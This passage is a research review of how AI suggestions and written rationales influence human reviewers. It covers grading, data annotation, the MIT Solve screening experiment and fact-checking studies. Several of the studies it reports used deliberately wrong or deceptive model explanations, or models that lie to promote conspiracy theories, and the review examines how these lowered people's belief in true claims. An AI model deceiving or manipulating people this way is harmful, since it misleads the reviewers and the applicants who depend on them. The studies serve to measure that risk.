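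The ratings don't fit this account well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. If they thought the AI was less able, a belief in its superior ability can't explain why they deferred to it more than to a colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the most surprising finding was that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable, yet deferred to its harsh marks more. Elsewhere the paper associates the AI label with *higher* perceived competence, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings.

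Teachers also gave these ratings after entering their marks, so some may have rated the grader in a way that justified those marks. Randomisation supports the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, but the reason for that effect is a guess. Perceived competence is a plausible explanation, and so is a broader tendency to give negative judgments more weight.

The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In each of these groups, the AI label widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points. The researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. The estimates are imprecise, so the true differences between groups may be much smaller.

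### Checking suggested labels

Data annotation shows more clearly how a verdict affects people when it comes without reasons. Annotators attach labels to pieces of text, and research teams increasingly ask a model to suggest the labels first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who worked with and without such suggestions. They mainly labeled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". The full paper reports 410 annotators, but the conference abstract reports 350.

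Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's labels, without reasons, in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list described as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the screen.

Unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given, while those who saw its suggestions chose 81–87%, depending on the format. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Seeing suggestions from a second model, Llama, also made annotators more likely to choose its labels, though the effect was somewhat smaller.

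Annotators followed the suggestions whether or not they were told the source. The three formats, one of which never mentioned AI, differed by at most six percentage points on the majority measure. Together with the Greek experiment, this suggests that annotators are influenced mostly by seeing an answer on the screen, and that saying it came from AI adds to the influence only in some circumstances.

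Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were not obviously careless. They spent 66–79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without suggestions, although some of that time went to an extra question about the suggestions. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators and felt more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues show that the suggestions changed the labels a great deal, but they can't show that the change was harmful, because they have no independently correct labels to compare against. These labels are matters of interpretation, and a suggestion can remind people of something they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a labelling project that reveals the model's answers only after annotators have made their own first judgment, the model found examples that people had missed.

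The results show that the reviewed labels no longer work as a test of the model. GPT-4 was scored using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. It scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions, though its labels were the same. An organisation that builds its reference standard from AI-assisted reviews will therefore underestimate how often its model is wrong.

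The study is less informative about rejection. A list of suggested labels implies that no other label applies, and annotators may well drop a correct label because it isn't on the list. The published figures mostly describe how often annotators adopted the model's suggestions, so we don't know how often they dropped correct labels for this reason.

### Missed errors and needless corrections

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and workers were asked whether it was correct. ("Scopes" are standard categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers had chosen the values by hand, so they knew which were wrong and why, and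 they counted both the wrong values that workers accepted and the correct ones that workers rejected. Each worker checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had errors.

Workers were right about two-thirds of the time, and what they missed depended on the kind of error:

- They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, for example by swapping two digits.
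- They caught about 77% of errors in which the number was in the table but belonged to another year or scope.
- They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the counting rules, although a summary of those rules was at the bottom of every screen.

Anyone can spot a swapped digit by comparing two numbers, but a reviewer can spot a broken rule only if they understand the rule and think to apply it. A value given without reasons doesn't prompt them to apply it, whereas a good rationale would at least name the rule.

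The hardest item of all was a correct value. To see that it was correct, workers had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it, even though the AI had endorsed it. The rest rejected it without being given an argument or a negative verdict, so these false rejections count toward the reviewers' own error rate *r* in the formula for false rejections.

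A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a short survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who were more favourable. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who saw three wrong values at the start did about as well afterwards as workers who saw three correct ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth didn't help.

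Whether an organisation should hire sceptics depends on how many of the values they will review are wrong. The sceptical workers came out ahead in a test where more than half of the values were wrong, but they also rejected more correct values. To take invented figures, suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong values and rejects 35% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 25%. On the mix that Beck and colleagues used, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If only one value in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 66% of the time and the enthusiast about 74%.

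The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the workers only had to flag a wrong value, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. The second group flagged fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. The AI always presented its value as correct, so the extra work favoured acceptance. If a funder asked reviewers to justify themselves only when they overrode an AI's "reject", the extra work would probably favour rejection, and more good proposals would be turned down.

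Like the Greek experiment, this one had no group that worked without the AI, so it can't show how many of the mistakes were due to the suggestions.

### Noise, bias and ambiguity

People who label data with models usually sort the errors by cause. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which goes the same way every time, as when a model always scores one style of writing too low. According to *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), systematic errors share a cause, so a single fix can remove many of them, whereas random errors have no single root cause and set a practical limit on how well the system can do. That guide puts hallucinations in a separate category because the model produces them regardless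 of what the text contains.

In other cases there is no single right label. Two competent people can read the same excerpt, apply the same instructions and disagree. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to measure how much of a model's apparent error is really ambiguity of this kind. (They call ambiguity "systematic" and the model's own failures "random", which is nearly the reverse of common usage.) They have two trained people label some of the same items under the same instructions. If people disagree with the reference labels on a share *h* of items, and the model does so on a share *m*, then

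error due to the task = m × h ÷ (h + m)

and the rest of *m* is the model's own fault. The researchers apply this separately to near misses and to larger errors.

On four educational labelling tasks, GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5. Almost all of the improvement was in the error that the formula assigns to the model, while the error it assigns to the task changed by less than 1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models do little about ambiguity. The formula would tend to give this result whether or not they are right. If *h* is 10%, reducing *m* from 40% to 30% lowers the task's share only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever caused the errors. Their broader point, that agreement with human labels has a ceiling on ambiguous tasks, doesn't depend on the formula.

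Random errors are isolated, so several reviewers will usually outvote them, though less reliably if they all see the model's label first. The errors that survive are scattered across the dataset, where they mostly make it harder for analysts to find patterns later.

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones because the errors that reviewers miss fall on the same kind of candidate. A reviewer who sees one case at a time has little chance of noticing the pattern. In a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose between applicants without suggestions. When a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, they followed its picks about 90% of the time. Each pick may have looked reasonable, and the bias was visible only across many picks.

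When an item is ambiguous, a reviewer can agree with the model without making a clear mistake. The model's reading is defensible, so she accepts it, and one reading replaces the range of opinions that independent reviewers would have had. In the New York conversations, unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. In grant review, independent reviewers would fund some borderline proposals and reject others, but if the model tends to reject them, nearly all of them may fail.

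### The baseline for rationales

Reviewers can therefore fail to correct a wrong negative verdict even when it comes with no argument. In the Greek experiment, the two groups that saw a harsh mark had the same student work and the same list of correct answers. Only the stated source of the mark differed, and that was enough to keep marks lower. If a reviewer follows a model's mistaken "reject" that came with a rationale, the rationale may have persuaded her, or she may have been influenced by the verdict's source, as those teachers were.

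The same team has registered an experiment that could help separate the two. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) plan to assign 500 teachers to each of three groups. One group will grade without AI, one with an AI's suggested mark, and one with the same mark and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the suggested marks will be wrong. The registry lists no results. The third group will also see extra information about the task and the marking criteria, so even a clear difference between the last two groups would not isolate the effect of the rationale.

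## Do reviewers turn down good proposals more often when the model explains its rejection?

The most direct evidence comes from the MIT Solve experiment. Seeing GPT-4's rationales led screeners to reject more submissions than seeing its recommendations alone, but only when the objection was a matter of opinion. That the extra rejections included good submissions is less well established. The researchers have claimed it more firmly in each version of their paper, and the most striking number comes from a podcast.

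### How the experiment worked

MIT Solve gives the winners of its challenges $10,000 each, plus coaching and access to further funding. Staff first discard about half the applications. Outside judges then choose finalists from the rest, and the finalists pitch to a panel. Lane and colleagues studied only the initial screening. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and asked people whether each should go on to the judges.

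Screeners apply five criteria in order, and a submission that fails any of them is out:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the venture have at least a prototype?
3. Does it address the challenge question?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough that an outside reviewer should spend time on it?

Solve's regular screeners told the researchers that they regard criteria 2, 3 and 4 as objective. They treat 1 and 5 as subjective, or a matter of gut instinct.

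GPT-4 assessed every submission against each criterion separately. The prompt included one passing and one failing example from the previous year and told the model to let nothing through that didn't clearly meet the criterion. The model wrote about 200 words of reasoning and then gave a percentage, so the reasoning could influence the verdict. It recommended passing 20 submissions, rejecting 11 on objective grounds and rejecting 17 on subjective grounds. (In the published prompt, the placeholder for the passing example describes a submission that Solve had filtered out, and the failing example is one that it had let in. This is probably a slip in the write-up. If GPT-4 really saw the examples that way round, its recommendations were worse than they needed to be.)

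Of the 228 screeners, 72 counted as experts because they worked for Solve or had ties to it as reviewers or affiliates. The other 156, called "community screeners", were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 students and recent graduates from an international leadership programme. Each person worked in two of the three conditions (no AI, bare recommendations, recommendations with rationales), in random order, and screened 5 to 15 submissions in each. They made 3,002 decisions in total, and an average of 21 to 24 people judged each submission in each condition. Everyone had the full application on screen and a timer counting down from two and a half minutes.

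The bare recommendation in this experiment included a pass or fail on each of the five criteria, so screeners knew which one the submission had supposedly failed. Screeners in all three conditions could also open an AI-written summary of the application, which makes the unaided group an imperfect baseline. This shouldn't distort the comparison between bare recommendations and rationales, since both of those groups could open the same summary.

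### More rejections, on matters of opinion

The share of screeners who rejected a submission depended on what GPT-4 had recommended and on what they saw:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale | Added by the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 submissions) | 22% | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| Reject on objective grounds (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% | −3 points |
| Reject on subjective grounds (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% | +12 points |
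| All 48 submissions | 32% | 38% | 43% | +5 points |

Of the three widely circulated figures from this experiment, only the 12-point rise for subjective rejections measures the effect of the rationales. It comes from the 2024 version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* *The Narrative AI Advantage?* also reports that AI assistance made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission, but that figure pools both AI groups and compares them with people working alone.

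The third number comes from the 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, in which Lane and colleagues report that people with AI assistance were 19 points more likely to agree with the model. Most of that is the effect of the verdict, since agreement was almost as high with bare recommendations as with rationales. (The abstract of the 2025 conference version gives the increase as 19%, which is a different quantity. Going from 54% without AI to 73% with bare recommendations is a relative increase of 35%.)

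One possible reason that rationales matter for subjective rejections and not for objective ones is that a subjective "fail" gives the screener nothing specific to check. A screener who sees "fail" next to the prototype criterion can look for a prototype in the application, so a rationale adds little. When the "fail" is next to "good enough to read", the rationale supplies an argument where there was none. Lane and colleagues concluded from interviews with 11 of Solve's staff that people often give a submission the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it, which fits this explanation. A well-written paragraph about weak community engagement, for example, may look like a clear reason.

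The 12-point effect is fairly solid for these submissions. The researchers calculated a 0.006 probability of so large a difference arising by chance, and the estimate barely moved when they adjusted for the submission and the reviewer. But their standard errors are about as small as they would be if all 1,018 decisions on subjective rejections were independent. Those decisions concerned only 17 submissions, and everyone who judged a given submission with rationales read the same ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of these 17 sets of rationales, but weaker evidence about the effect of rationales for other submissions.

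The evidence for the 5-point difference across all submissions is weaker. The researchers support it with a test that compares all three conditions at once, which can't show that the two AI groups differ from each other. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 1 to 9 points.

### Did good submissions lose out?

More rejections are not necessarily worse decisions, since some of the submissions deserved to fail. To check, the researchers had MIT Solve judges rate the submissions separately. Each judge rated a random six of the 48 on four qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each submission. If screeners choose well, the submissions they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they fail. The regression results in the 2024 version imply these gaps, in rating points:

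| Quality | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Potential impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

GPT-4's recommendations helped people separate stronger submissions from weaker ones, with or without rationales, so they contained useful information. The 2024 version also concludes that people with bare recommendations chose better than people with rationales. The estimates favor bare recommendations on three of the four qualities, but even the largest difference between the two AI groups, 0.065 points with a standard error of roughly 0.055, is too small to distinguish from chance.

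These averages are also a poor measure of false rejections. The judges' ratings of the submissions that screeners failed are a closer one. Submissions that failed when screeners had rationales scored about 0.04 points higher on alignment, innovativeness and impact than those that failed when screeners saw only a recommendation, and 0.02 lower on feasibility. We would expect this pattern if rationales led screeners to fail a few good submissions, but differences this small could easily be noise.

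In later versions the researchers drew firmer conclusions.

| Version | Effect of rationales on decisions | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 points more rejections on subjective grounds | Bare recommendations better than no AI and better than rationales |
| 2025 | More reliance on the model | Both AI groups better than no AI; rationales no better than bare recommendations, and possibly costing good submissions |
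| 2026 | More reliance, especially on recommendations to reject | Bare recommendations better than no AI; rationales not better, with substantially more false rejections |

In the abstract of an early conference version, also from 2024, Lane and colleagues reported only the rise in rejections and did not say whether decisions got worse. In the 2025 abstract they wrote that rationales "may actually increase rejection of high-potential solutions". By 2026 they had dropped the "may", and Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes them as finding that rationales led evaluators to disproportionately follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives".

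The 2026 version also has a different scoring method. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, the researchers compared each decision with four experts' judgments and classified it as correct, a false acceptance or a false rejection. Rationales reduced false acceptances and increased false rejections. But reviewers also went along with the model when it approved ideas the experts considered poor, according to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reproduces part of a Computerworld report.

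The 2025 and 2026 versions conflict on one point. The 2025 version reports that people with rationales made better decisions than people with no AI, and the 2026 version reports that they didn't. The change in scoring could explain this, because someone who rejects three more weak submissions and three more good ones makes the same number of errors as before, even if the average ratings change. The number of screeners is the same in every version, so the firmer wording seems to come from new analysis of the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

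About two-thirds of the 228 evaluators were students or recent graduates, though both Wright and Okoone describe the group as experienced. The effect of the rationales on subjective rejections did not differ detectably between experts and non-experts.

### The 80% and 40% figures

The most dramatic result appears in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast interview with Charles Ayoubi, one of the paper's authors. Ayoubi discusses submissions that GPT-4 recommended rejecting and that experts later rated very highly. Screeners overrode the recommendation 80% of the time when they saw it alone, but only 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale. On these figures, rationales tripled the false rejection rate for those submissions, from 20% to 60%, and accounted for two of every three false rejections by screeners who saw them.

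This is the quantity that matters, but it is hard to trace. Neither percentage appears in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* or in the abstracts of the 2025 versions. Ayoubi didn't mention how many submissions or decisions the percentages are based on, or how high a rating had to be to count.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many well-rated submissions GPT-4 recommended rejecting. Across all 28 submissions it recommended rejecting, screeners overrode about 40% of recommendations without rationales and 35% of those with them. Rationales therefore lowered the override rate by about five points overall, compared with 40 points on the well-rated submissions. If rationales made no difference to the other submissions, the well-rated ones made up about an eighth of the 28, or three or four submissions. With about 21 screeners for each, the figures for well-rated submissions would rest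 on roughly 65 to 85 decisions per condition.

The number is probably four or fewer, perhaps five if Ayoubi was rounding generously. If it were ten, rationales must have made screeners override the other 18 rejections about 32% of the time instead of 18% to keep the overall drop at five points. Those overrides would mostly be false acceptances, but according to Okoone, rationales reduced false acceptances. This reasoning assumes that Ayoubi was describing the same set of decisions.

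If the decisions were independent, a gap of 40 points would be hard to attribute to chance, even with 65 decisions on each side. The small number of submissions is a bigger concern. With three or four sets of rationales, one unusually convincing set could account for much of the drop, and another sample of 48 submissions might have none like it. The results suggest that rationales can halve the rate at which people rescue good submissions, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often this will happen to another funder.

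If the model wrongly condemned three or four of the 48 submissions, a screener who worked through all 48 would reject one or two more good ones with rationales than without. That matters a lot to the applicants affected, and the extra rejections would accumulate at an organisation that handles over 2,000 applications a year.

### Did people stop checking?

The researchers' explanation has changed along with their conclusions. In 2024 they relied on mouse clicks, recorded for 1,959 of the decisions. They reported that screeners who clicked more were more likely to override objective rejections, especially when given a rationale, and took this as a sign of scrutiny.

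Their regression results don't quite support that. Unaided screeners who clicked more on these submissions were more likely to reject them. Among screeners who saw rationales, this association was much weaker, but more clicks still went with more rejections. So people who clicked a lot behaved more like unaided screeners, which may well mean that the model influenced them less, but they did not pass more submissions than people who clicked little. Clicks are also an awkward measure of effort here, because anyone who failed a submission had to use extra clicks to select the criterion it had failed.

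For subjective rejections, more clicking was associated with more rejections when screeners had only a recommendation, and less clearly when they also had a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that people with only a recommendation search the application to find out what the model objected to, while people with a rationale don't feel the need. But the two estimates are too close together, given their margins of error, to show a difference. If this interpretation is right, the people who searched further on their own tended to end up agreeing with the model, so searching wasn't what kept submissions from being rejected.

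In 2025 the focus shifted to the text of the rationales. Lane and colleagues report that how persuasive the rationales were, and how consistent they were across the five criteria, drove agreement. They suggest that people use coherence as a shortcut, and find the comments more believable when those on the prototype, the technology and the overall quality all fit together.

Coherent rationales could mislead screeners because one model wrote all five from the same application. If it misread the application once, it could repeat the mistake under several headings, and five matching objections would then be little stronger evidence than one. However, the study didn't randomly assign persuasive and weak rationales to submissions. Each submission had a fixed set, and a submission with real flaws is easier to criticise convincingly and consistently. Screeners may have agreed with coherent rationales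 partly because they recognised bad submissions. Separating the effect of the rationales from that of the submission's quality would take several rationales of different quality for the same submission.

The 2026 version states the mechanism most strongly. As Wright quotes it, rationales suppress correct, or "productive", overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". According to Okoone, the researchers also note that people tend to give negative information more weight, which would help explain why the effect is concentrated in rejections.

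The timing data make this substitution plausible. Screeners with rationales had much more to read, yet they spent about as long on each decision as everyone else, with average differences of around two seconds after adjustment. At an ordinary reading speed, one 200-word rationale takes about 50 seconds, a third of the recorded time, and all five would take around four minutes. Any time screeners spent on the rationales almost certainly reduced the time they spent on the application.

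Eye tracking in a different setting gives similar evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, but those participants accepted no more of the AI's advice than they did without explanations. Reading an explanation instead of checking the work doesn't always change the decision, and it probably matters most when the advice is wrong and the explanation gives no sign of it.

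### How far the result carries

In this experiment, a rejection counts as false if the judges thought the submission was good. Their ratings are opinions about early-stage ventures, and different judges would have given somewhat different ones. If we select the submissions that GPT-4 rejected and the judges liked, we will partly be selecting cases where the judges were generous, so some of the "wrong" recommendations may have been right.

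This problem affects the error count more than the comparison between conditions. Screeners in every condition judged the same submissions, so a generous judge can't explain why people rejected them more often after reading a rationale. At worst, the rationales persuaded people to reject submissions of debatable merit.

The disagreement was also partly about standards. Solve wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries, and the researchers set GPT-4 up accordingly, but unaided screeners passed 68%. On the 17 subjective rejections, where unaided screeners passed 76%, the disagreement may often have been about how much weakness to tolerate rather than what a submission's weaknesses were. Rationales that made screeners stricter therefore partly served Solve's purpose. If only half of the submissions can go forward, screeners must reject some decent ones, so the rationales needed to help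 them reject the right ones. The judges' ratings give no sign that the rationales did this better than verdicts without rationales.

The pace of the work also limits the result. Two and a half minutes is enough to skim an application but not to investigate an objection to it, so a reviewer has good reason to rely on a summary of what's wrong. Grant panels often spend far longer on each proposal. With an hour, the reviewer of the soil-sensor proposal would have time to read the methods section and find the staggered start. But a timed experiment can't show whether she would do so after reading a confident paragraph about the missing comparison group.

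The recommendations came from an April 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably recommend rejecting fewer good submissions, and so would persuade reviewers to reject fewer of them. But its rationales would probably also be more specific, better tied to the text of the application and harder to dismiss at a glance, so reviewers might accept a larger share of its remaining mistakes. If a newer model wrongly recommended rejecting two submissions instead of four, but reviewers followed both recommendations, applicants would be only slightly better off than they were with the older model and its rationales.

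## Can a model argue people out of an answer that is known to be true?

Whether a rejection at MIT Solve was a mistake depended on the judges' opinions. Laboratory experiments can use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell when an argument has moved people away from the truth. These experiments, mostly with online workers and students, show that a model's arguments can lower people's belief in something true. But seeing the model's verdict alone usually misleads people more than adding the argument does. Some experiments found that the argument had no effect, and in one it helped people catch the model's mistakes.

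### Arguing against common sense

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguments could sway people's judgments about everyday life, where people should be hard to mislead. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of common sense, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Online workers in the US then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible a single answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study by the same group.

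One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer because people in many households share bedrooms and the person might not have a radio there. The argument only describes circumstances in which the answer would be wrong, and gives no new evidence about this person.

| Answer | Questions | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
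|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Social | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Correct | General | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong | Social | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Wrong | General | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the general ones. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by only 0.47 and 0.45. The falls were also larger as a share of the available room, at 45% and 32%, compared with about 18% and 17% for the rises. The difference is therefore not explained by correct answers having more room to fall than wrong answers had to rise.

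On the social questions, correct answers with an argument against them scored slightly lower (2.72) than wrong answers with an argument for them (2.81). A model that argued against the right answer and for the wrong one could therefore have reversed people's ranking of the two, although nobody in the experiment saw that combination.

The comparison between the two directions is less reliable than it looks because it relies on the older ratings. Even arguments *for* correct answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes listeners doubt it, since they may wonder why it needs defending. The new raters may also have been stricter than the old ones, or people may avoid the top of the scale once they have any text to consider.

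We can leave out the older ratings by comparing how people rated an answer when the model argued for it with how they rated it when the model argued against it. Ratings of correct answers were lower with the opposing arguments, by 1.12 points on the social questions and 0.63 on the general ones. Ratings of wrong answers were lower by 0.96 and 0.90. By this measure, ratings of correct answers were not consistently easier to change than ratings of wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence that a model's arguments affect how people rate correct answers, but weaker evidence that arguing people out of the truth is easier than arguing them into an error.

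The arguments may also have lowered some ratings more than others. On the general questions, the paper reports that only a third of the answers were rated lower after an argument against them, yet the average rating fell by 0.76 points. Either those answers lost more than two points on average, or the paper counts small changes as no change.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to accept or reject anything, so it doesn't measure false rejections or false acceptances. It also had no group that saw only the word "implausible", so the effect of the verdict can't be separated from the effect of the argument. Some of the drop may also have been reasonable, because "correct" in these tests means the answer that most people find most likely, and someone who remembers that bedrooms can be shared has another relevant fact to consider.

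### Rejecting true claims

Rejecting a true claim in fact-checking is a clear case of false rejection. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment with language models in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. One group had no help. The other groups saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by a 2023 version of ChatGPT that included its verdict, both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

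People were right 59% of the time without help, 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. The explanation took them about a minute per claim and the passages two and a half. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, and the benefit depended on that:

| ChatGPT's verdict | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

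When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did 14 percentage points worse than people with no help. Si and colleagues call this difference significant, but with 16 people in each group it is only about 1.7 times its standard error, which is borderline. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

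The 35% combines cases where ChatGPT called a true claim false with cases where it called a false claim true. The experiment had no group that saw only the verdict, so it can't show how much of the drop the reasons caused.

Showing people both sides made them rely less on wrong explanations, but they did no better overall than people given the Wikipedia passages. This version also left out ChatGPT's verdict, so the improvement may have come from hearing the other side, from not being told the answer, or from both. The opposing case could be very weak. In the paper's example, the claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, which is true. ChatGPT's case against it rested on counting proposals for future missions as visits and on the argument that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13.

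A larger experiment at MIT did test verdicts both with and without reasons, and its results can be split by whether the item was true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The feedback was deliberately wrong for some headlines, but participants learned this only at the end.

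The paper's regression results imply these average ratings:

| Headline | Right label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

Labeling a true headline false instead of true lowered people's belief in it by about one point even without an explanation, enough to take it below the middle of the scale. Adding an explanation to the wrong label lowered belief by another 0.25 points. This is the closest laboratory result to a reviewer being persuaded to reject a correct proposal, although it measures belief rather than a decision to reject.

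In the text of the paper, Danry and colleagues give a much larger figure, 0.72 points, for the extra harm that explanations do to true headlines. That number is only one term in their regression. The full effect of adding an explanation to a wrong "false" label is the sum of four terms:

−0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.25

The corresponding sum for false headlines wrongly called true is −0.07 + 0.32 = +0.25. In this experiment, explanations reduced belief in true headlines about as much as they increased belief in false ones. The paper's significance tests apply to the separate terms, so we don't know the margin of error for either sum.

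Another 610 people rated trivia statements, and explanations made less difference there. A wrong label lowered belief in true statements by 1.38 points compared with a right label, and the drop was about 0.18 points larger with an explanation. Explanations made almost no difference for false statements wrongly labeled true. None of the added effects of explanations was statistically significant.

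According to the paper's title, deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones do. Part of that difference may come from the 1-to-5 rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by at most one point after an honest explanation, but down by as many as three after a deceptive one. A bigger change therefore doesn't necessarily mean the deceptive text was better written or more convincing.

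Danry and colleagues also checked whether the explanations followed logically. When an explanation supported a false headline, bad logic made it less effective, by about 0.23 points. When it argued against a true headline, bad logic had almost no effect (0.02 points). The difference between these two results is within the range of chance, so they are not firm evidence that reviewers would fail to see through a badly argued rejection.

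A model that can respond to objections in a conversation may be harder to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in first trials, models won people over 82% of the time when arguing for a true position and 60% of the time when arguing for a false one. By the final trials, the figures were 81% and 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About half of the models' conversations in the experiments contained false statements or faulty reasoning.

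Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could lie, and they raised and lowered belief substantially, with true arguments having no consistent advantage over false ones. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The participants were unsure about the theory to begin with, so the experiment measures how readily people adopt a false belief rather than give up a true one.

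### Bare answers and answers with reasons

Marusich and colleagues tested persuasion directly in their experiment, in which people judged students and earners from a table of facts. They predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately. Instead, people followed the model most often when its explanation was neutral, and accuracy hardly changed. Extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 23–24% in the two persuasive groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

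This experiment measures agreement and overall accuracy, not false rejections in particular. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have taught them when to distrust a confident explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether each answer was correct. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them correct, from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

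| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

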